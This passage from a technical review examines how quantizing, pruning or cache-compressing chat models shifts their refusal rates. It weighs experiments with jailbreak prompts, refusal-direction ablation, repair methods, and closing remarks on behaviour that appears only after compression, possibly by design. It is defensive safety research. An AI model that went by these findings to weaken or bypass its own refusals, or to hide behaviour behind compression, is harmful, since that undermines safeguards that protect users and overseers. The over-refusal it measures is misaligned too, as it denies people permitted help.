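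Based on human labels, the shift is 19.4 points, with a 95% interval from 6.0 to 33.4. Kaya labelled all 101 pairs of replies that the judge had labelled differently. In 34 of them only the 4-bit reply was harmful, and in 9 only the original's was. That difference contributes only 4.4 points across 562 requests. The other 15 points come from a random sample of 50 pairs, representing the 461 requests where the judge had given both replies the same label. For most of those 461, the judge had found neither reply harmful. Each sampled pair from that group counts for about 16 requests and can move the estimate by 2.8 points, so a handful of pairs accounts for most of the estimate. The human labels are therefore good evidence of the shift's direction but little evidence of its size.

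Llama-3.2-3B moved the other way. The original complied with 45.0% of the jailbreak prompts and the 4-bit build with 34.8%, a drop of 10.3 points when calculated from unrounded percentages. The drop was 7.2 points when a second classifier, Llama Guard, scored responses to the same prompts, and 5.0 points when the judge scored responses to another set of harmful requests. The 8-bit build's drop was 1.3 points, which chance could easily explain.

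Kaya had chosen this test after trying 200 other jailbreak prompts, on which Llama's compliance fell by 14.5 points and Qwen3-4B's rose by 10.0. On the 400 new prompts, Qwen3-4B's rise shrank to 3.8 points and was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. An auditor who stopped at 200 prompts would have reported Qwen3-4B's rise as a third shift, because effects that stand out in a small first sample often shrink on retesting.

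Each shift appeared in only one of the two situations. Llama's rate did not change when Kaya wrote the start of its replies to the 562 harmful requests, and Qwen2.5-3B showed no clear change on the jailbreak prompts. When Kaya also wrote the start of the replies to the jailbreak prompts, Llama's drop almost disappeared (1.3 points), so the drop seems to depend on Llama writing its own opening.

### Does a drop in compliance mean a safer model?

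Llama's 4-bit build also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak (15.2%, compared with 9.5% for the original), so it was not simply safer. Its refusal rate on plainly worded harmless requests from XSTest hardly changed (17.2% to 16.8%), so the jailbreak style caused the extra refusals.

The measure *d*′ describes how well a model separates harmful requests from harmless ones. If every jailbreak prompt that the model did not fulfil counts as a refusal, these figures give a *d*′ of 1.44 for the original Llama and 1.42 for the 4-bit build. The 4-bit build separated the two kinds of request about as well as the original, but refused more readily. These values are approximate because the judge used different instructions for harmful and harmless requests, and the comparison on harmless requests was exploratory (*p* = 0.017 before any correction).

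Qwen3-4B changed in the opposite direction. Its 4-bit build refused 12.4% of the harmless jailbreak-style requests, down from 21.0%. Its compliance with harmful requests also rose slightly. If that rise is real, the main change in this model too may be a shift in its refusal threshold.

### Building the controls

The first-order estimate, Σ *g*·*e*, predicts the effect of each control. Suppose a model has only four weights, and a unit increase in each changes its margin in favour of refusing by 2, −1, 3 and 1 respectively.

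| Disturbance | Errors on the four weights | Change in margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real rounding error | 0.04, −0.02, 0.01, −0.03 | +0.10 |
| Reversed | −0.04, 0.02, −0.01, 0.03 | −0.10 |
| Shuffled (one of 24 orders) | −0.03, 0.04, −0.02, 0.01 | −0.15 |
| Half size | 0.02, −0.01, 0.005, −0.015 | +0.05 |
| Double size | 0.08, −0.04, 0.02, −0.06 | +0.20 |

Reversing the rounding error moves each weight by the same amount in the opposite direction. If any disturbance made the model more compliant, the reversed error would too. If the effect depends on the particular errors, reversing them should make the model less compliant.

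Shuffling keeps the same errors but assigns them to different weights. Kaya shuffled them only within each group of 64, so every group kept its own errors. A single shuffle can move the margin either way, but in this example the average over all 24 orders is zero. Random noise replaces the errors with draws from a bell curve, scaled so that each row of a matrix changes by the same total amount as under rounding.

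The half-size and double-size versions test whether the shift grows in proportion to the error, as the first-order estimate predicts. No real quantizer produces these versions, which Kaya stored as ordinary 16-bit models.

As a check, Kaya also added the unaltered rounding error to the 16-bit weights. The same two shifts appeared, so they were caused by the new weight values rather than by low-precision arithmetic.

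### What the controls showed

The table gives each version's net shift from the original, in percentage points. A positive number means more harmful replies or more compliance.

| Version | Qwen2.5-3B, reply begun for it | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real 4-bit build | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Real error added to 16-bit weights | +4.8 | −10.7 |
| Reversed error | −3.0 | +3.7 |
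| Shuffled error, three versions | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Random noise, three versions | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Half-size error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Double-size error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The six random versions averaged +0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 for Llama. Reversing the error reversed the sign of both estimates, although neither reversed result is clearly different from zero by itself. From the reversed error to the doubled one, the shift changed almost linearly, by +4.6 points per unit of error for Qwen2.5-3B and −7.2 for Llama. Kaya concludes that both shifts depend on the specific rounding error. The results are evidence against the idea that these models have a general tendency to refuse less, or more, whenever something disturbs their weights.

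These results do not show that rounding error affects models differently from random noise of the same size. Random versions can average zero even if each one has a real effect, and single versions moved Llama by anything from −7.3 to +6.5 points. The 4-bit build might be one more draw from that range. Kaya's intervals for the gap between the 4-bit build and the random versions account for the choice of prompts, but not for the choice of random versions. If the random results follow a bell curve, a seventh random version would land at least as far from the average of the six as the 4-bit build did about 5% of the time for Qwen2.5-3B and 15% of the time for Llama. The straight-line relationship between the size of the error and its effect doesn't show a difference either, because a fixed pattern of random noise would probably also have an effect in proportion to its size.

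For Qwen2.5-3B, some further evidence suggests that the resemblance between certain builds is not chance. A build that used groups of 32 weights shifted by +4.1 points, one that mixed 4 and 6 bits shifted by +8.0, and an AWQ build shifted by +4.8. These are not independent confirmations, because the first two use the same kind of rounding as the standard build, and the mixed build also shares most of its weights with the standard one.

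Llama's three shuffled versions shifted by an average of −4.8 points, almost half the shift from the real rounding error, while the three noise versions averaged +2.5. Shuffling within groups keeps the larger errors in the groups whose weights cover the widest range, whereas the noise matches only the total error in each row. Part of Llama's shift may therefore come from where the large errors are rather than from the exact error on each weight, but three versions of each kind are too few to be sure.

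Two 4-bit builds of the same model can affect refusal differently, whether a build's errors are special or just an unlucky draw, so the distinction matters little in practice. This variation helps explain disagreements of several points between audits. It is a less convincing explanation for Kadadekar's losses of 40 points or more, which are much larger than anything Kaya saw.

### Why a likelihood check can miss a shift

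Kaya measured general damage by the likelihood each version assigned to the original model's replies to 200 harmless prompts. The half-size version of Llama had a perplexity only 0.5% higher than the original's on these replies, but its compliance rate on jailbreak prompts was 5.8 percentage points lower.

The likelihood of a model's own replies is close to its maximum at the original weights, so moving the weights in almost any direction lowers it. Near this maximum, the drop grows roughly with the square of the distance moved, so halving the error should cut the loss in likelihood to about a quarter. The shift in refusal is proportional to the error, so it falls only by half. As the error gets smaller, the loss in likelihood becomes undetectable before the shift in refusal does.

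A change in likelihood also doesn't show whether harmful replies became more or less common. For Qwen2.5-3B, the real error raised perplexity by 15% and the reversed error raised it by 14%, but the estimated shifts in harmful replies had opposite signs. MXFP4 raised perplexity by 30%, more than any other working 4-bit build of the model, but its rate of harmful replies changed by only −0.7 points.

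### Why another 4-bit format moved neither model

The llama.cpp format Q4_K_M changed the rate by −1.2 points for Qwen2.5-3B and +2.5 for Llama, and both intervals included zero. It still changed the judge's label on 15.8% and 11.5% of requests, respectively, but with no clear net direction.

Q4_K_M and the build with groups of 32 both use about 5 bits per weight, and the latter did shift Qwen2.5-3B, so a larger file does not explain Q4_K_M's result. Q4_K_M chooses its scales and rounded values differently, so it leaves different errors on the same weights, and the products of gradient and error can cancel where those of another format add up. Kaya's measurements could not have predicted this. These results do not show that the format is safe in general, because they cover only two models, and the interval for Qwen2.5-3B runs from −4.4 to +2.1 points.

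### How much weight the experiment can bear

The models have 3 to 4 billion parameters and come from two developers. Larger models may refuse by wider margins, in which case any pattern of errors would change fewer refusals. All replies were limited to 128 tokens, but tripling the limit on 150 prompts did not remove either shift.

The labels are a bigger concern. Kaya was the only human annotator and labelled the two replies in each pair side by side, without knowing which build had written which. The judge, itself a 4-bit model, labelled far fewer replies harmful than Kaya did. If it missed the same share of harmful replies from every build, the measured shifts would be smaller but keep their signs. But only the main test of begun replies has human labels, so the comparison with shuffled, reversed and random errors depends entirely on the judge's labels.

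### The same controls on a trained preference

Masud and Shefa (2026), in *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, used similar controls on a harmless preference in a larger model. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on number sequences written by a copy of the model that had been instructed to prefer pandas. The sequences contained no reference to pandas, but when asked for its favourite animal, the trained model gave "panda" a probability of about 55%, compared with 17% for models trained on neutral sequences.

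Two 4-bit methods then moved this preference in opposite directions. HQQ, a quantizer that needs no tuning sample, raised the probability to 61–67%, and NF4 lowered it to 28–30%, although the sizes of their errors differed by only about 4%. Shuffling HQQ's errors four times gave probabilities from 25% to 77%. The preference was stable at 8 bits. This is stronger evidence than Kaya's that errors of equal size can have very different effects, because the shifts are larger and two separately trained copies of the model agreed closely in most conditions.

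The preference was much steadier in models trained on text that stated it openly. HQQ and NF4 left those models at 50–53%, and the four shuffles left them at 38–50%. Developers also train refusal on explicit examples, so refusal may behave more like the openly taught preference. But the openly trained models needed only nine training steps and their weights changed by a different amount, so Masud and Shefa could not tell whether the steadiness came from the training text or from these differences.

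### Noise and general ability

Whether artificial noise harms ordinary ability more than rounding error of the same size depends on the model. Gong, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes Quantization for Large Language Models Hard?*, rounded weights and activations to 8 bits in two BLOOM and two LLaMA models, then replaced the rounding errors with artificial ones of the same total size. Accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, was similar with both kinds of error in BLOOM but clearly worse with the artificial errors in LLaMA.

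The harm depended little on the shape of the noise distribution and much more on which numbers received the larger errors. Noise proportional to each number's size did the least harm, while noise that was largest on the smallest numbers almost destroyed the models. Two disturbances of the same total size can therefore have very different effects, even when neither is connected to refusal.

Real rounding can also do more harm than noise of the same size. In *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026) found that rounding activations to 4 bits can turn most of the small ones into zeros. This deletes part of the signal and makes the model worse at retrieving information from its input than equally large noise does. When they first rotated the activations to spread out extreme values, the errors behaved much more like noise.

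The pattern of errors may matter less for identifying which answers are fragile. Khan and T (2026), in *One Model, Two Precisions*, tested whether a second, disturbed copy of Qwen3-0.6B could reveal the 8-bit copy's wrong answers by giving them a low probability. The AUROC was 0.55 when they disturbed the copy by 4-bit rounding and averaged 0.60 with noise of equal size, ranging from 0.53 to 0.65 across three draws. This would fit an explanation in which any disturbance can change an answer with a small margin, and the pattern of errors determines the direction of the change. But both scores are near chance, and the 4-bit copy was badly damaged, with an accuracy of 37% against 50%.

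### Noise that weakens refusal

Other experiments found that random noise does weaken refusal on average. In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) disturbed Llama-3-8B in several ways and measured attack success on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests.

| Disturbance | Perplexity | Attack success (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 8.28 | 10.7 |
| 4-bit weights | 9.03 | 21.0 |
| Weight noise, weakest | 10.43 | 14.7 |
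| Weight noise, strongest | 20.75 | 16.7 |
| Activation noise, weakest | 9.58 | 14.2 |
| Activation noise, strongest | 22.33 | 23.3 |

Rounding the weights to 4 bits nearly doubled attack success while raising perplexity less than any of the noise did. Liu and colleagues did not make the noise the same size as the rounding error, so the table cannot show whether the pattern of the errors caused the increase in attack success. It does show another case in which perplexity failed to rank disturbances by their effect on refusal.

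The rise under noise seems to conflict with Kaya's averages near zero. One reason may be that the original Llama-3-8B resisted almost 90% of the attacks, which left few compliant replies that could become refusals. Attacks on the original Qwen2-7B succeeded 29.7% of the time, and this rate changed less consistently, to between 24.9% and 31.4% under weight noise and to 27.7% with 4-bit weights. But the starting rate cannot fully explain the difference, because Kaya's Qwen2.5-3B also began with far more safe replies than harmful ones and hardly changed on average.

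The noise was probably also stronger than Kaya's. Even the weakest weight noise raised Llama-3-8B's perplexity by 26%, while Kaya's random versions of Llama-3.2-3B had perplexity 6–7% above the original model's, though measured on different text. Kaya cites earlier work in which random changes to the weights left average safety intact within a certain region around the original weights. Stronger noise may fall outside that region, and it also makes the replies harder to score. Under the strongest activation noise, attack success was 23.3% according to HarmBench's classifier but 62.7% according to Llama Guard.

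## Evidence from inside the models and from repairs

Kaya's matched perturbations suggest that a build's particular rounding errors determine whether it refuses more or less often, but they don't show what those errors disturb inside the model. Some researchers look for the damage by comparing a model's activations before and after compression. Others restore or retrain part of the compressed model and check whether its refusals return.

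### The refusal direction

A model's activations at one layer and one token are a list of thousands of numbers, or equivalently a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a single direction in this space largely controls whether a chat model refuses. Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used the same method on compressed models. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model, averaged the activations for each kind, and subtracted one average from the other:

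refusal direction = average for harmful instructions − average for harmless instructions

Each combination of layer and token position after the instruction gives one candidate direction. Chhabra and Khalili tested the candidates on another 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions. Removing the right direction from the activations should make the model comply with harmful instructions, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones. They kept the candidate that did this best.

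Researchers quantized Llama-2-7B Chat and Llama-3-8B Instruct with AWQ and with LLM.int8(), an 8-bit method, and also pruned half of the models' weights. In every compressed model they analysed, a single direction still controlled refusal. They compared it with the original model's direction using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The similarity was at least 0.99 in the quantized models, an angle of about 8 degrees or less, and ranged from 0.34 to 0.90 in the pruned models.

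Chhabra and Khalili conclude that pruning harms refusal by moving this direction, and that quantized models are safer because quantization leaves it in place. Their results for the pruned models make this doubtful. The table shows the share of 100 harmful requests that each model fulfilled, without and then with an attack string appended. For the Wanda builds, the tuning sample was either harmful requests that had been refused or ordinary instructions.

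| Model | Version | Cosine with original | Plain requests fulfilled (%) | With attack string (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | original | 1 | 16 | 9 |
| Llama-2-7B | Wanda, refusals | 0.35 | 17 | 13 |
| Llama-2-7B | Wanda, ordinary | 0.54 | 17 | 24 |
| Llama-2-7B | magnitude | 0.34 | 60 | 35 |
| Llama-3-8B | original | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Llama-3-8B | Wanda, refusals | 0.73 | 1 | 4 |
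| Llama-3-8B | Wanda, ordinary | 0.90 | 4 | 13 |

Two versions of Llama-2 had almost the same cosine, but one fulfilled 17% of plain requests and the other 60%. In both models, using refusals as the tuning sample moved the direction further than using ordinary instructions, yet left the model more resistant to the attack string. The fulfilment rates are also rough, because a program counted every reply without a refusal phrase as fulfilling the request.

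Part of the drop in cosine similarity comes from the search for the best candidate direction. For every pruned version of Llama-2, the search selected a different token position than it did for the original model, and directions from two positions may differ even within one model. The 0.90 for Llama-3 is the only result from a pruned model in which both the layer and the position stayed the same.

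Chhabra and Khalili gave no attack results for their quantized models, so they could not test the other half of their explanation. Kadadekar measured the refusal direction and the refusal rate in 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds. The cosine stayed above 0.97 in all of them, including two builds of Llama-3.2-1B whose refusal rates, by keyword count, fell by 62 and 68 points. A model can therefore keep its refusal direction and still refuse much less often.

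The change of program between the original and quantized models may partly explain this result. Kadadekar apparently measured all the activations in the same software, so the change could have lowered the measured refusal rates without affecting the direction.

### How refusals can change while the direction stays

Even a real loss of refusals need not alter the direction. Suppose harmful requests average 10 units along it and harmless ones 2, and later layers turn any value above 6 into a refusal. Rounding then lowers every request by 1 unit. The averages become 9 and 1, so the difference between them is still 8 and the cosine is exactly 1. But a harmful request that was at 6.5 is now at 5.5, and the model complies. In general, any shift *s* that affects both kinds of request equally cancels out:

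(harmful average + *s*) − (harmless average + *s*) = harmful average − harmless average

Cosine similarity also ignores length. If the averages moved to 8 and 4, the difference between them would have the same direction but half the length, and more requests would lie close to the threshold. Damage in the later layers could also raise the threshold from 6 to 7 without moving any request.

Kaya looked for such shifts by measuring how far each request lay along the original model's refusal direction just before the model wrote its next token. When Kaya wrote the start of a compliant reply for Qwen2.5-3B, 4-bit quantization lowered the average position by 0.80. Reversing the rounding error raised it by 0.13, and doubling the error lowered it by 2.16. These changes fit the model's behaviour, since the 4-bit build gave harmful replies more often and doubling the error increased their number further.

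Other results did not fit this pattern. MXFP4 lowered the position by 0.61 and one version with random noise lowered it by 0.66, but neither made the model more compliant. On jailbreak prompts, the standard 4-bit build lowered it by 1.42, nearly twice as much as with begun replies, but Qwen2.5-3B's compliance showed no clear change. Across 15 builds, the rank correlation between position and compliance was −0.44, which was not statistically significant.

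The 4-bit build of Llama-3.2-3B raised the position by 0.13, as expected for a model that complied less. Across 14 builds, the correlation between position and compliance was −0.54, which was just statistically significant. But the version with the doubled error lowered the position by 0.33, even though it complied least of all.

These mismatches may arise partly because an average includes many requests far from the threshold, where a small movement changes nothing. Rounding errors in the later layers can also amplify or cancel the movement before the model chooses a word. The measurement is correlational, and Kaya does not claim to have found the mechanism behind either shift.

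### Other signals inside the models

Kadadekar tried three more probes on the same builds. One measured the entropy of the reply's first token and another measured changes in the model's confidence, but neither separated the builds on Kadadekar's danger list from the others.

In the last probe, Kadadekar marked the 5% of neurons in each tested layer whose activity differed most between harmful and harmless prompts. These neurons took on 1.39 times as much quantization error as the rest, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (*p* < 0.000001). But the excess error appeared across the builds generally, whether or not they were on the danger list, so it does not explain why some builds lost refusals and others kept them.

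With only 11 quantized builds, a correlation would have to be about 0.6 to reach statistical significance, so all these tests could miss a moderate relationship.

Kadadekar had more success with a score based on the text of the replies. It combines four changes in how a model refuses, such as whether it still uses its most common opening and how many different openings it has. The score flagged all ten builds that had lost refusals while keeping their quality (nine on the danger list and one near miss), and left 23 of the 45 compressed builds in a low-risk group. However, Kadadekar chose the score's weights and cut-off using the same builds. The danger list is also based on keyword counts, which depend on wording, so a model that still refused, but in new words, could both score badly and appear to have lost refusals.

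Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Alarm*, measured recognition of danger separately from signs of compliance. For each layer, they estimated how a small change in the activations affects the final layer, and used this to translate the activations into words that the model was ready to use. They took the 100 strongest words in each layer just before the reply began, and counted those about danger or refusal and those about helping. In the table, recognition is the AUROC for separating harmful prompts from harmless ones by their danger words, and compliance is the same measure using words about helping.

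| Model | Recognition, 16-bit | Recognition, 4-bit | Compliance, 16-bit | Compliance, 4-bit | Harmful replies, 16-bit (%) | Harmful replies, 4-bit (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.975 | 0.975 | 0.662 | 0.675 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.979 | 0.973 | 0.242 | 0.280 | 6.7 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.973 | 0.969 | 0.497 | 0.545 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.895 | 0.854 | 0.597 | 0.644 | 20.4 | 18.8 |

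Recognition declined very little under 4-bit quantization, except in the smallest model. The harmless prompts also contained alarming words, so the models could not succeed by reacting to vocabulary alone. As a check on the method, Prosvirnin and colleagues also tested a copy of Qwen3-4B whose developers had edited out the refusal direction. It scored only 0.593 on recognition and fulfilled 90% of the harmful requests.

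In the tests by Prosvirnin and colleagues, the compliance measure rose in all three Qwen models, but none of the four models gave more harmful replies at 4 bits, and their refusal of harmless prompts changed by at most one percentage point. These behavioural results do not support the paper's claim that increased compliance on dangerous prompts is the main vulnerability of quantized models. The compliance words are also ambiguous, because they occur in polite refusals that offer other help. Gemma-2-9B, for instance, scored 0.662 on the measure while refusing 96% of the harmful prompts. Like Kaya's positions, the rise in the compliance measure is an internal change that did not appear in the replies.

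### Quantizing the attention cache

A server can also quantize the attention cache, which stores the key and value vectors for earlier tokens, without changing the weights. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* attributes much of the resulting loss of refusals to a few channels (positions in these vectors) whose values span a far wider range than the rest.

Suppose one channel spans a range of 60 and another a range of 2, from −1 to 1. If they share a 4-bit scale, the step is 60/15, or 4, so every value in the narrow channel becomes zero. With its own scale, the narrow channel would have a step of 2/15, or about 0.13. The variance of the error grows with the square of the step, so separate scales remove this share of the error in the channels that carry refusal:

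1 − (average squared range of those channels) / (squared range of the widest channel)

In this example the share is 99.9%. If the channels that matter for refusal themselves have a wide range, such as 54, separate scales remove only 19%.

The paper's diagnostic applies the same idea to behaviour. A tester quantizes the most sensitive layer twice, once with a shared scale and once with a separate scale for each channel, and compares how many refusals turn into compliance. Separate scales prevented all such flips in Gemma-2-9B and 87.5% of them in DeepSeek-7B. The lowest figure among the eleven models was 50%. The paper also describes a type of model in which refusal depends on the widest channels and separate scales prevent fewer than 30% of flips, but none of the eleven was a clear example.

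The location of the sensitive layers varied widely. In Qwen2.5-7B, quantizing the first layer alone to 3 bits flipped 69% of refusals. In Yi-1.5-9B, 33 of the 48 layers each flipped more than 10% of refusals when quantized alone. *The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, by Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, argues that training after the initial text-prediction stage, rather than the model's architecture, determines how widely refusal is spread.

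The repairs need no training. The user either keeps the most sensitive layers of the cache at 16 bits or gives every 64 channels their own scale. Diagnosing a model takes about 35 minutes on one processor. These are some of the results on AdvBench:

| Model | Cache bits | Repair | Refusals lost before (%) | Refusals lost after (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 | first 2 layers at 16 bits | 90.3 | 1.9 |
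| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | scale per 64 channels | 91.8 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 3 | scale per 64 channels | 51.6 | 7.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3 | first 15 layers at 16 bits | 43.8 | 6.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 4 | scale per 64 channels | 15.2 | 7.3 |

The memory overhead is higher than the paper states. Its figures of 7% for Qwen2.5-7B and 47% for Phi-3.5-mini are the shares of layers kept at 16 bits (2 of 28 and 15 of 32). A 16-bit layer takes up four times as much space as a 4-bit one, so Qwen's cache grows by about 21%. Phi's cache becomes three times as large as the plain 3-bit cache.

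Because these repairs add no safety training, they are good evidence that the damage was local, but they do not show that it was specific to refusal. Qwen2.5-7B's perplexity had already risen 1,803-fold with a 6-bit cache, and its score on an instruction-following test had fallen from 69.5% to 16.8%, so its first two layers evidently matter for nearly everything the model does. Gemma-2-9B's general performance also collapsed at 2 bits. In Mistral-7B, whose perplexity had hardly changed, the repair prevented only about half of the loss.

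Keeping the first four layers of Qwen's cache at 16 bits worked less well than keeping only the first two. The paper attributes this to interference where 16-bit and 4-bit layers meet. Another possible reason is that errors in different layers partly cancel, so removing some can leave others no longer offset.

The results in the table count only refusals that turned into compliance, so they do not show over-refusal, which a damaged cache can also cause. With a 2-bit cache and no repair, Yi-1.5-9B stopped refusing 55% of the unsafe prompts it had refused before, while its refusal rate on safe prompts rose from 2% to 85%.

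An 8-bit cache can still flip many refusals if its number format is unsuitable. In vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, an FP8 cache flipped 30.3% of Qwen2.5-7B's refusals with the E5M2 encoding and 7.1% with the more precise E4M3. In a simulation, evenly spaced 8-bit values flipped only 0.2%.

### Keeping chosen weights at 16 bits

A repair to a quantized model can succeed by undoing damage in a particular place or by making the model more cautious in general, which would lower attack success even in a model that compression had not harmed. To show that the damage was local, researchers would need to restore the original values of a few weights and get better results than from restoring the same number of randomly chosen weights. The repaired model should also refuse the same requests as the original model and refuse few harmless ones.

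*Q-resafe* describes a method that comes close to this test. It multiplies each weight by its gradient to estimate how much the model's predictions on a sample of replies depend on that weight. It then keeps the weights with the highest scores at 16 bits and converts the rest to 4 bits. Chen and colleagues tested this on two models with six sampling settings. On average, attacks succeeded 24.6% of the time against the original Llama-2-7B, 36.4% against a plain 4-bit AWQ build, and 25.0% against the protected build. For Gemma-7B, the figures were 9.7%, 15.9% and 10.3%. Scores for general helpfulness stayed close to the original's.

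The 8-bit results cast doubt on whether this is the nearly full restoration it appears to be. Plain 8-bit AWQ also raised Llama-2's attack success, to 34.6%, almost as much as 4-bit AWQ did. An 8-bit step is 17 times smaller than a 4-bit one, so rounding error should have caused far fewer flips. The original and AWQ builds may have differed in some other way, such as the software used, and the protected builds may have avoided that difference.

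By default, the method treats 60% of the weights as critical. Protecting that many weights at random would also help. If the gradients are spread evenly, removing the error from 60% of the weights reduces σ, the typical size of the change in the margin, from 0.5 to 0.32. A refusal with a margin of 0.3 then has a 17% chance of flipping instead of 27%. The comparison includes no build with randomly protected weights, so it cannot show how much the scoring contributed.

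Al Hakim and colleagues developed a related method called critical weight protection. They score each weight by how sensitive the model's predictions are to it on AdvBench, minus that sensitivity on ordinary instructions. They compute a fairness score the same way, using sentences about stereotypes, and add the two scores. The method needs 128 examples from each collection and no training. The main version keeps the 60% of weights with the highest scores at 16 bits and uses AWQ to quantize the rest to 4 bits.

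For Llama-3.1-8B, the shares of safe replies on MultiJail were:

| Version | English (%) | Korean (%) | Arabic (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 83.3 | 15.2 | 31.9 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 80.6 | 9.6 | 24.7 |
| AWQ with protected weights | 90.3 | 66.1 | 89.1 |

The Korean result is 51 points better than the original model's, which protection alone cannot explain. Protected weights keep their original values, so protecting every weight would only reproduce the original model. The gain must come from rounding errors in the other 40% of the weights, or from some other difference between the versions. Those errors may have made the model more cautious in Korean and Arabic, where the original was very unsafe, or they may equally have made it refuse any unusual request. MultiJail cannot be used to distinguish these possibilities because it contains only harmful requests.

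The gains in English were smaller, partly because AWQ had done little harm there. On Do-Not-Answer, attacks succeeded 6.1% of the time against the original model and 6.0% against the plain AWQ model. With 60%, 40% and 20% of the weights protected, the rates were 4.3%, 5.1% and 4.8%. If the method worked by shielding critical weights, protection should matter more when there was damage to prevent, and it should move the rate toward 6.1% instead of below it.

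A further objection is storage. Keeping 60% of the weights at 16 bits and 40% at 4 bits takes an average of 11.2 bits per weight, not counting the record of which weights stay at 16 bits. That is more than an 8-bit build uses, and Al Hakim and colleagues' 8-bit builds lost little safety. Keeping only 20% at 16 bits lowers the average to 6.4 bits, a more useful size, but that version scored 73.8% on SafetyBench, compared with 75.9% for plain AWQ and 76.5% for the original model.

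### Retraining and strengthening refusal

The main version of *Q-resafe* retrains the quantized model. For each prompt, it collects one reply from the original model and one from the quantized model. It then uses direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of a preferred reply relative to a rejected one. The original model's reply is always the preferred one. The training changes only the highest-scoring weights and stores the changes in the same low-bit format.

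Chen and colleagues varied how many weights the training could change in a 4-bit Llama-2-7B, and scored each version's conversation on MT-Bench.

| Weights open to change (%) | Attack success (%) | Processor-hours | MT-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 42.2 | – | 6.4 |
| 20 | 13.9 | 0.5 | 6.6 |
| 40 | 5.5 | 0.8 | 6.8 |
| 60 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 7.1 |
| 100 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 7.3 |

The repair is effective and takes little compute, but it is weak evidence about where the damage was. Safety kept improving as more weights were allowed to change, until more than half of them could. In another comparison, ordinary preference training, which does not select weights, reached 1.5% in 9.6 hours, against 1.6% in 1.2 hours for *Q-resafe*. Selecting weights therefore saved time but did not make the model safer. The retrained model also scored higher on MT-Bench than the original model's 6.65, so the training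 did more than restore what quantization had removed.

Quantization was probably not the main cause of the 42.2% starting rate either. That model had gone through QLoRA, which quantizes a model and then trains a small set of additional weights, in this case on harmless conversations. Training on harmless conversations can weaken refusal by itself, though the effect was clearest with harmful examples. Training the full-precision Llama-2-7B on ten harmful examples raised its attack success rate from 0.3% to 50.0%.

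Chen and colleagues did not measure over-refusal. A model that had learned to decline anything suspicious would do well on their attack tests, and could keep a good MT-Bench score because few MT-Bench questions are sensitive. They also did not retrain the full-precision model in the same way. If attacks on that model had also become less successful, that would have suggested that the method adds safety training more than it repairs damage from quantization.

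For pruned models, Chhabra and Khalili propose a much lighter repair, which they call AIRD. It changes the weights of one layer so that the layer's output leans further along the original model's refusal direction:

new weights = *W* + α**rr**ᵀ*W*

Here *W* is a matrix of the pruned model's weights, **r** is the original refusal direction and α is 0.01 or 0.02. The product **rr**ᵀ*W* gives the part of the layer's output that points along **r**, so the formula makes that part slightly larger. The repair requires no training, but it fills in some of the zeros in that layer, which slightly reduces the saving from pruning.

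In the magnitude-pruned Llama-2-7B, the repair reduced the success rate of plain harmful requests from 60% to 48%. The original model's rate was 16%, so this recovers about a quarter of the loss. In the version pruned with ordinary instructions, the success rate of the attack strings fell from 24% to about 14%. Scores on five general tests changed by 2 points or less. Chhabra and Khalili did not test the repaired models for over-refusal, although their own experiments had shown that adding enough of this direction makes a model refuse harmless instructions. Pushing any model toward refusal should make attacks fail more often, so the partial success does not show that a displaced direction caused the damage.

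A developer could also act before or during compression. Kadadekar points to newer methods such as *Q-realign* (2026), which combines quantization with renewed safety alignment, but did not test them. Liu and colleagues, who had measured attack success under random noise, propose using zeroth-order optimization to make the full-precision model more robust. This training method compares the results of small random changes to the weights, so it can favour weights that still work when disturbed.

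In the margin model, such training can help by widening the margins of refusals or by shortening the gradients, so that the same rounding error moves the margin less. Either doubling a margin of 0.3 or halving a σ of 0.5 reduces the chance of a flip from 27% to 12%. Wider margins could come with more over-refusal if training simply pushed every request toward refusal. Shorter gradients would protect both decisions to refuse and decisions to answer, so testing whether harmless requests also flip less often could help distinguish the two mechanisms.

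## Behaviour that appears only after compression

Rounding turns many different full-precision models into the same quantized model, so testing an original cannot by itself establish how its quantized copy behaves. Suppose the rounding step is 0.1 and a model's decision depends on which of two weights is larger. In one model, the weights are 0.14 and 0.06. In another, otherwise identical model, they are 0.06 and 0.14, so it makes the opposite decision. Both pairs round to 0.1 and 0.1, so the quantized copies are identical and at least one of them must behave differently from its original.

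Two models that behave alike before quantization can behave differently after it. Suppose a behaviour depends on the difference between two weights, which are 0.16 and 0.08 in one model and 0.14 and 0.06 in the other. The difference is 0.08 in both models, but rounding each weight to the nearest 0.1 increases it to 0.1 in the first model and removes it in the second. Most quantized models still resemble their originals because few behaviours depend on such small differences between weights. Exceptions can arise by accident or by design.

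### Forgotten knowledge that returns

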